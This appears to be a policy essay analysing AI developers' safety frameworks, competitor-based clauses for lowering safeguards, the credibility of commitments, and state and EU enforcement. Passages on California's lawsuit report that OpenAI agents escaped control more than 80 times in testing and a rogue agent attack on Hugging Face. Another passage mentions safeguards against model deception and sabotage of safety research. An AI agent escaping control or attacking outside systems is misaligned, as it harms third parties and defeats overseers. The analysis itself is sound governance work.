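The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. The estimate assumes that pretraining is paused while other research and development continues. It comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates the research that produces its successors.

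Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. The percentage is probably low because researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods and running smaller experiments, then use the results in the delayed model.

A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects accumulate. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones in the automation of work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people.

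| Wait before a new model can help build the next | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The results are medians, and the ranges around them are wide. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

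If these estimates are roughly right, a developer can postpone a training run without losing much of its position. Such a delay also does little to slow AI, so it is useful mainly for what the company does with the time. Six weeks spent securing a model's weights before the model exists could be worth much more than two or three days. Recurring waits slow the developer more, but if only one company adopts them, a rival may reach the same milestones first.

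In 2026, developers stopped parts of their work for weeks, or withheld a model for months, and stayed at the frontier. This counts against applying the premises about rivals and position to every delay. Nobody tried a pause of a year or more, so the premises remain largely intact for pauses of that length.

### Lost trust and the duty to press for regulation

Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research group GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

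Williams and Freund came to a more favorable view after comparing Anthropic's options. If the company had kept the commitment and honored it, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the commitment and used the exception for careless competitors, it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk, even when that was untrue. Williams and Freund preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly and publish more about risks and plans. They had already doubted that it would pause.

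Their comparison doesn't settle the complaint about trust. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The adviser accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression but points out that it had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Even if all six premises are true, they show only that the promise was unwise. They don't excuse letting people rely on it for more than two years, and people who relied on it have good reason to discount the company's next promise.

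Anthropic's argument also creates an obligation. Williams and Freund reason that if a company can't act safely because its competitors won't, it should press hard for rules that bind them all. In March, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. Amodei went considerably further in his September and November essays, first calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI and then outlining legislation.

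Yet competition is only part of Amodei's case against a pause. In November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what others do. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. When Amodei supported a joint pause in January, he didn't say how long it should last. If the benefits and his confidence in safety are enough for him to reject a long pause, solving the collective-action problem would not produce one.

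Williams and Freund also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals, or requiring board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level. None of the six premises is a reason to reject these promises, because they require little of the company and would not make it fall behind its competitors. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work, which suggests that it could meet a staffing minimum, but a single transfer doesn't commit it to maintaining one.

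## Clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

A developer that doubts it can keep a strict promise alone can add an exception for when rivals are less careful, instead of dropping the promise. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, explicitly or implicitly compare the company's own risk with that of competitors' models.

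### How the wording changed

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its 2023 exception for extreme emergencies with a much broader one that did not require an emergency. The new exception applied if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions therefore posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide" to lower its own requirements in response, because it would be adding only a little to the danger. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation.

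Anthropic removed the clause in February 2026. It can still argue that its models add little to an existing danger, but must do so publicly. Mowshowitz said the rewrite ended Anthropic's commitment to withhold potentially unsafe models even if someone else had released one first, but that commitment had had an exception since October 2024. The adviser who led the rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned readers in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is fair for the later versions, but the 2023 exception was so narrow that few readers would have expected it to cover ordinary competition.

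Google's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. This made the entire framework conditional, but Google did not say how it would decide whether the condition was met, or commit to telling anyone. Google deleted the sentence in September 2025, but added comparisons with other companies' models to its rules for accepting risk.

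Google also changed its example of when it might relax its recommended security levels. In February, the example was a Google model no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version dropped the condition about risks, and the example became a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the September version, listed its main changes but left out the new wording about competitors. Google kept that wording almost unchanged in April 2026.

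Meta's February 2025 framework included a comparison with other models in its definition of the critical threshold. A model reached that threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival had already released a model with the same abilities, Meta's model could hardly have met that test. Meta might then never have had to decide whether to lower its safeguards, because its model would not have triggered the strictest ones.

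In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaces its earlier framework. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. The old test still applies in one part of the critical threshold, which covers releases whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. Several of the cyberattack scenarios are measured against a world without frontier AI, so in those scenarios a rival's model no longer makes Meta's look safer.

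### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI had no lowering clause in 2023. It added one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the conditions are the most detailed of any developer's. The clause applies if another company develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical capability opens new ones. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of danger, but only if it:

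- rigorously confirms that the other company has done this;
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". Fortune (2025) reported that under the clause OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, and the clause's wording supports that reading. However, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the clause doesn't make clear whether OpenAI could end the halt because a rival had weaker safeguards.

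Anthropic seems to have deleted its clause without ever using it. It introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own in May 2025, while the clause was in force. Its current policy also says that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it slowed development instead of using the clause. Google has not promised to announce such a decision, so it could relax a safeguard because of a rival without outsiders noticing.

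### Three things a company would have to know

All these clauses rest on the argument that stronger safeguards achieve little when attackers can switch to a less protected model. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear that strict safeguards will put them at a competitive disadvantage, though no framework states this motive.

Safety rules in other industries also compare risks. European transport regulation, for example, includes a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A lowering clause instead takes a careless competitor as its standard. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers.

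A company can't honestly use such a clause unless it knows that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model must rely largely on what the rival publishes, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Developers sometimes cooperate on evaluations, which would give better evidence, but a careless rival has little reason to take part.

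The company would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and others may not be visible in a model's behavior. Developers can also produce equally safe models with different training methods. The British government's testers could not properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's filters, and a competitor would normally have less access than they did.

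Finally, the company must not add meaningful risk by lowering its safeguards. OpenAI's framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's old clause didn't define a "small" one. The company would need to decide which safeguards it could relax and by how much, and show that its stronger safeguards were preventing almost no harm. That is hard to show for misuse and implausible for accidents and loss of control.

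Commercial pressure makes a company more likely to lower its safeguards by mistake, because it encourages the company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. Even a company with fairly good judgment could often be wrong when it lowers them. Suppose lowering safeguards would be harmless in 20 percent of cases, and a company recognizes 90 percent of these but wrongly approves lowering in 15 percent of the others. It would then lower its safeguards in 30 percent of all cases (18 + 12), and 40 percent of those decisions would be mistakes.

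OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation before it weakens its safeguards in response to a rival, so they should stay in place if it can't tell what the rival is doing. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such standard of proof, and it also covered rivals that had not yet crossed a threshold.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Standards can fall even if companies judge every case correctly. They can fall suddenly when one developer abandons a safeguard and the others treat its new level as their baseline.

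In the earlier example of three developers, attackers succeed 2 percent of the time if all three models have misuse filters. If one developer removes its filter and every attacker switches to its model, the rate rises to 20 percent. The other two can then truthfully argue that removing their own filters would add no risk. If they remove them and the first developer later restores its filter, the rate stays at 20 percent, although it would have returned to 2 percent if the others had kept theirs. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to restore a safeguard when the rival improves.

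Safeguards can also erode gradually. A company might reasonably consider a 5 percent increase in risk too small to matter. But if companies accept ten such increases in a row, each measured from the level left by the previous one, total risk rises by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). No regulator is responsible for monitoring the total. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep" from companies' use of marginal risk.

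A fixed baseline would make the problem visible, because the second 5 percent increase would appear as a total increase of about 10 percent. OpenAI's clause allowing weaker safeguards has no such baseline, although the company uses one when it assesses whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons, comparing the model with the tools available in 2021.

### Staying more protective than the rival

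OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the other developer to avoid a race to the bottom. This condition does very little to prevent a sudden drop in safeguards, because it requires a company to beat only the developer that triggered the clause and sets no minimum margin. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI and a second careful company are at 90, and a third company drops to 40. Without the condition, both careful companies could fall to 40. If both had adopted it, they could still fall to 41.

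A promise to stay more protective than *every* rival would work much better. Neither careful company could then go below 90, because it would fall behind the other. But such a clause would be useful only to a company already ahead of everyone else, so few companies would have much reason to write one.

The existing condition, that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival, is better at preventing companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. If they all followed it and judged each other accurately, none could use the clause to drop below another. But it doesn't stop OpenAI from repeatedly weakening its safeguards in response to a rival that has made no such promise. Suppose the two start with equal risk, the rival's risk rises by 5 percent in each of ten rounds, and OpenAI stays one round behind. OpenAI is more protective than the rival after every round, but its own risk ends up 55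 percent higher than at the start.

Mistakes could cause a decline even if every company followed the condition. Suppose two companies take turns adjusting their safeguards, and each underestimates the other's by 10 percent, then sets its own 5 percent above that estimate. Each adjustment will leave a company's safeguards 94.5 percent as strong as the other's (0.9 × 1.05), so after ten adjustments safeguards will be about 43 percent weaker. OpenAI's promise to share supporting information helps because it gives the rival a chance to point out the mistake.

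OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, assesses whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. Among other factors, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this assessment, so the committee could accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival, and OpenAI would not have to stay more protective than that rival.

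### Open exceptions and silent breaches

A company may secretly break a strict promise, and the public may learn nothing until an employee speaks out or something goes wrong. Williams and Freund preferred an openly dropped promise to one that Anthropic wouldn't keep, and the same reasoning supports a clause like OpenAI's. If OpenAI uses the clause, the public learns that the company has weakened a safeguard and can examine its reasons.

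This defense works only if the company has to announce its decision, so it doesn't support Google's version. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The defense also assumes that the company would break its promise without the exception. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's slowdown on Astra suggest that developers sometimes keep costly commitments without waiting for rivals to match them, and in such cases an exception only makes those commitments easier to abandon.

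Liability law gives companies a reason not to use these clauses. A company that introduces a safeguard shows that it knows about the risk. Williams and colleagues argue that if the company later weakens the safeguard because of a competitor and someone is hurt, it will find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Publicly acknowledging the change, as OpenAI promises to do, could become evidence against the company, so a company that weakens its safeguards also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

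The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues think its Commitment 6, on security, appears to allow a company to compare its security risks with those of open models. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a similar one. Williams and colleagues are less sure that the Code allows such comparisons for the safety measures in Commitment 5.

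In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI. This framework has no lowering clause. If the remaining risk from a model is above an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it without further safeguards. The Preparedness Framework still governs OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Where these laws apply, a competitor's weaker safeguards could therefore at most excuse OpenAI from the safeguards it had added voluntarily. How much protection would remain depends on what level of risk is acceptable, which OpenAI is the first to judge.

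## What makes a safety commitment credible

A promise without a lowering clause is stricter than a promise with one, but it influences rivals only if they believe it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a kidnapper who wants to release a victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but the promise achieves nothing because both of them know that a freed victim has no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful enough that the kidnapper could use it for blackmail. Talking to the police would then be worse for the victim than staying silent, so the kidnapper could believe the promise.

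A developer's safety commitment is credible only if, when the time comes to keep it, breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it. The expected cost of breaking it is the loss the company would suffer if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If a promised delay would cost $300 million and the company has a 50 percent chance of being caught skipping it, exposure must cost more than $600 million to make the company wait.

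### Sincere promises that become unattractive

Suppose a safety pledge immediately brings a company $100 million worth of goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance the company will later have to act on the pledge, at a cost of $300 million. The expected cost is $75 million, so the pledge is worth making even for a company that intends to keep it.

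If the pledge does fall due, the company already has the goodwill, and it compares the $300 million cost of keeping the pledge with the cost of breaking it. If breaking it would cost $200 million, the company is better off breaking it. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency. Anyone who foresees this won't believe the pledge, so the company won't get the goodwill.

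Raising the cost of breaking the pledge to $400 million would lead the company to keep its word. The pledge would still be worth making, because its expected cost would still be $75 million. A company can therefore gain by making its own promises expensive to break.

Anthropic's promise to pause followed a similar course. In 2023, the thresholds that might have forced a long pause were far off. By February 2026 they looked much closer, and the company dropped the promise before reaching them.

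### Reputation, governance, contracts and law

Most safety promises bind a company only through its reputation. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after it dropped its commitment to pause, and they expect the company to regain that trust only if it follows its new policy. A broken promise damages a company's reputation only if people notice and care. The damage is probably greatest for a company that attracts employees and customers through its reputation for safety, and smaller once several competitors have broken similar promises.

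Corporate governance can make a breach harder to hide. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its safety policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Embedded evaluators could make exposure even more likely. But the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, so these rules are much better at preventing secret breaches than at stopping the company from openly weakening its commitments.

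A contract gives the other party the right to sue if the developer breaks its commitment. A developer could, for instance, promise a large customer that it will maintain certain safeguards and pay damages if it doesn't. But the two parties can agree to waive the promise, and a customer eager for a new model might do so without asking the people the model could harm. Public pledges usually have no counterparty with the right to enforce them. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company takes several safety measures, including reinstating an earlier commitment to spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment and safety research.

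A company and its customers can waive the terms of a contract, but not a law. A government can also demand documents that journalists and customers never see.

### Promises with a hidden trigger

A conditional promise is harder to make credible than an unconditional one because outsiders must also know whether its condition has been met. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million, being caught breaking a promise to build it costs $400 million, and outsiders notice a missing safeguard 90 percent of the time. If the promise is unconditional, the expected penalty for breaking it is $360 million, so the company builds the safeguard. If the promise applies only when rivals have the safeguard too, and outsiders can establish that only half the time, the expected penalty falls to $180 million and the company does better by breaking the promise. Being caught would have to cost about $667 million to keep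 the conditional promise credible, compared with about $333 million for the unconditional one.

It is especially hard to show that Anthropic has broken its commitments on competitors, because they depend on what the company knows. They apply only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" of its competitors' care. Even if every competitor had strong safeguards, Anthropic could decline to match them because it found the evidence unconvincing. A critic would have to show what evidence the company had and how it should have weighed it. Appendix A of the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to look for that evidence.

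Even an entirely honest Anthropic would have the same difficulty, because it couldn't easily prove its honesty. A rival might be willing to build strong safeguards if it expected Anthropic to match them. To match them, Anthropic must notice what the rival has done, accept the evidence and then keep its word. If the rival thinks each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before, it puts the chance of a match at only about 51 percent. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer needed at least two-thirds confidence to be careful, which would require each step to be about 87 percent likely.

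An outside body could decide whether the condition had been met. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties judge every relevant developer's safety arguments.

### What companies disclosed about their White House promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who found flaws.

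Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only when they found enough evidence that the company had kept its promise. Two researchers scored each question independently and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

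The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple came last with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program for detecting insider threats.

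The pattern is consistent with companies mainly keeping promises that also serve their own interests. But the scores measure disclosure, and a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models, so they had few weights to protect.

Other scores may be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point also doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. The study is better evidence that the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word, and a company risks less by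 breaking a promise when the public can't tell.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that outsiders can verify, for example through a public progress report six months after a company signs. In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It calls for "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It would be hard to tell whether a company had broken such a general promise.

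### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and say what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains.

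The deadline made the first part easy to check. When it arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not done everything they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, listed xAI's as a draft. Four more companies later signed. In November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, still had no published framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

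At least 40 percent of the signatories missed the easiest part of the promise, which was to write and publish a document. These counts are weak evidence of whether companies would keep the harder promise to hold back a dangerous model. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, so it can make a breach unlikely by setting the threshold high.

### Changing a promise before breaking it

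A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's record of revisions contains several cases besides the pause. In October 2024 it raised the limit on accumulated improvements to a model between full rounds of testing from three months' worth to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also withdrew a promise to protect its ASL-2 models against distillation, reasoning that they were not yet dangerously capable. In July 2026 it narrowed its promise to show unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

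These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic published them. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. But a company can give the same explanation whether it has learned something or finds an old promise inconvenient, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which is true.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

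Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

SB 53 also makes exposure more likely. As National Law Review explains, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report problems, and whistleblowers who win in court can recover their legal fees. In September 2026, California added standards for independent audits and a registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

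A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in that much about every 18 hours. Several violations could cost more, and a court case would damage the company's reputation, but the fine alone would rarely deter a company from releasing an important model.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it did so as a precaution, since it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

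OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. The dispute again depended on a condition that outsiders couldn't check, and OpenAI clarified what the promise meant in the safety report it published with the model.

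California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

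The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state wants $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But the Attorney General also wants the court to order safer testing and take any profits from the risky practices, which could cost OpenAI far more. If the suit succeeds, a company could have to pay for breaking assurances that aren't in its official framework.

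Even a state with the power to demand documents can have trouble learning what happened. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Proving what Anthropic knew about its competitors' safeguards could be even harder.

### New York and the European Union

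New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The state's attorney general can sue them for making false statements or failing to meet reporting duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that amendments signed in March 2026 gave the act the same revenue threshold as California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

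Unlike California's law, New York's gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might therefore fill in details that California leaves to companies. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so both laws could still lose their force.

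In the European Union, companies choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the AI Act binds them either way. A company that signs agrees to write and follow a safety framework, and can then cite the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. If it ignores its framework, it loses that defense. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is enough to matter even in a decision about a major model.

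In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it intended to sign the Code and urged the state not to duplicate such rules. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during development and improve their cybersecurity. A company can make its own restraint believable by inviting a government to punish it if it breaks the rules, and a law binds its rivals too. A stronger law may also benefit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the head of an AI software company who warned that the cost of the new rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors.

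### How enforcement can weaken promises

Fines for breaking safety commitments could strengthen some commitments and eliminate others, because a company can avoid a fine by promising less. Suppose a company can announce either a modest safety target that it is certain to meet or an ambitious one that it has a 70 percent chance of meeting, and announcing the ambitious target would bring it $2 million more in goodwill. Without a penalty, it announces the ambitious target. If it would be fined $10 million for missing a target, the ambitious one carries an expected penalty of $3 million, so the company chooses the modest one. It would choose the ambitious target only if its chance of success rose above 80 percent. The threat of a fine might make it work hard enough to reach that level.

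Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents to address legal requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it will use other documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its statutory duties. OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, came three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says this framework applies the "relevant parts" of its broader Preparedness Framework.

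If courts treat only the compliance documents as the frameworks that SB 53 enforces, the companies' more ambitious promises will depend mainly on reputation. The companies may not have separated the two to avoid enforcement, since the voluntary policies cover matters that no law requires, and a single legal document can serve regulators in both California and Europe. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it attributed the change to the collective-action problem.

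Separate documents may not protect a company completely, because California's suit against OpenAI also relies on the company's public assurances. But a company worried about such suits could say less about safety in public. Legislators could limit this effect by setting minimum safeguards that a company must maintain regardless of what it has promised. A company that missed more ambitious goals could still avoid fines, as long as it honestly reported missing them.

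## Whether safety practices have spread between AI developers

A developer may influence its rivals by example even if nobody can enforce its promises. Anthropic's case for staying near the front of AI development depends on such influence, because Amodei expects rivals to copy its good practices as they compete for staff. If he is right, a safeguard that one company adopts alone may eventually protect people from every company's models.

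Strictly speaking, a practice spreads only when one developer adopts it because another did. But two developers can adopt the same practice for a common reason, such as a summit pledge, a new law or an accident that alarms both. A developer may also adopt a practice in name only, by publishing a policy that has the same headings as another developer's but leaves it free to act as before.

### How to recognize imitation

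Adoption dates are the easiest evidence to find, but they are weak evidence that one company imitated another. Suppose an observer initially thinks imitation and a common cause are equally likely. A company then adopts a practice two months after its rival, which would happen in 60 percent of cases of imitation and 40 percent of cases with a common cause. The probability of imitation rises only to 60 percent. If the company's policy also repeats an odd detail from the rival's, which would happen in half the cases of imitation but only 5 percent of cases with a common cause, the probability rises to about 94 percent.

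Comparing the companies that adopted a practice with those that didn't can also help show why it spread. If a pledge was the cause, the adopters should be the companies that signed it, even those that barely compete with the company that introduced the practice, whereas if competition for staff was the cause, they should be the companies that recruit the same people.

Companies' own explanations are less useful, because a company rarely gains by admitting that it copied a rival, and the rival gains by claiming the credit. To rule out adoption in name only, an observer has to read what the company that copied promised and, ideally, find a decision that the promise changed.

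### Safety frameworks before and after Seoul

After Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, other leading companies "followed suit", according to Obsolete. OpenAI published its own later that year, and Google did in May 2024. According to METR, these three companies were the only ones of the 16 original signatories with detailed policies by the time of the Seoul summit that month.

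OpenAI and Google are the developers most likely to have imitated Anthropic, since they compete closely with it and had not yet signed the Seoul pledge when they published their own policies. But they may have taken the idea for such policies from METR, which invented it and published a description of the basic components a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. Google may also have been preparing for the Seoul summit.

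The later frameworks seem much more likely to be a result of the pledge, which set the next summit as the deadline for publishing them. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025, just after that deadline, and listed the same twelve in December. Companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in late 2025. The other 12 are the only companies on METR's list of those with published frameworks, so every company on it also signed the pledge. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, still had no framework in mid-2026.

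METR found no framework from six of the signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Among the other signatories, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic could still have influenced these companies indirectly. The Seoul pledge has the same structure of thresholds and required safeguards as the policy Anthropic had published eight months earlier. If governments took the idea from that policy, Anthropic influenced nine more companies through the summit. But METR was also promoting the idea, so governments might have heard of it anyway.

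### Similar headings and different commitments

METR's December comparison looks for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
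| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 percent. The most demanding elements are missing most often. Four of the twelve companies don't say when they would stop developing a model, and five don't commit to testing in a way that avoids underestimating what a model can do.

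Companies whose frameworks share an element can also define it differently. Cohere's framework focuses more on malicious software, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophes. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with tools available in 2021, while Google asks how much expected harm it adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

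A few details suggest borrowing. For example, Anthropic's example of a person with basic technical skills was someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and Microsoft's example of a "medium-skilled actor" is someone with a similar education. But the two companies may have consulted the same experts.

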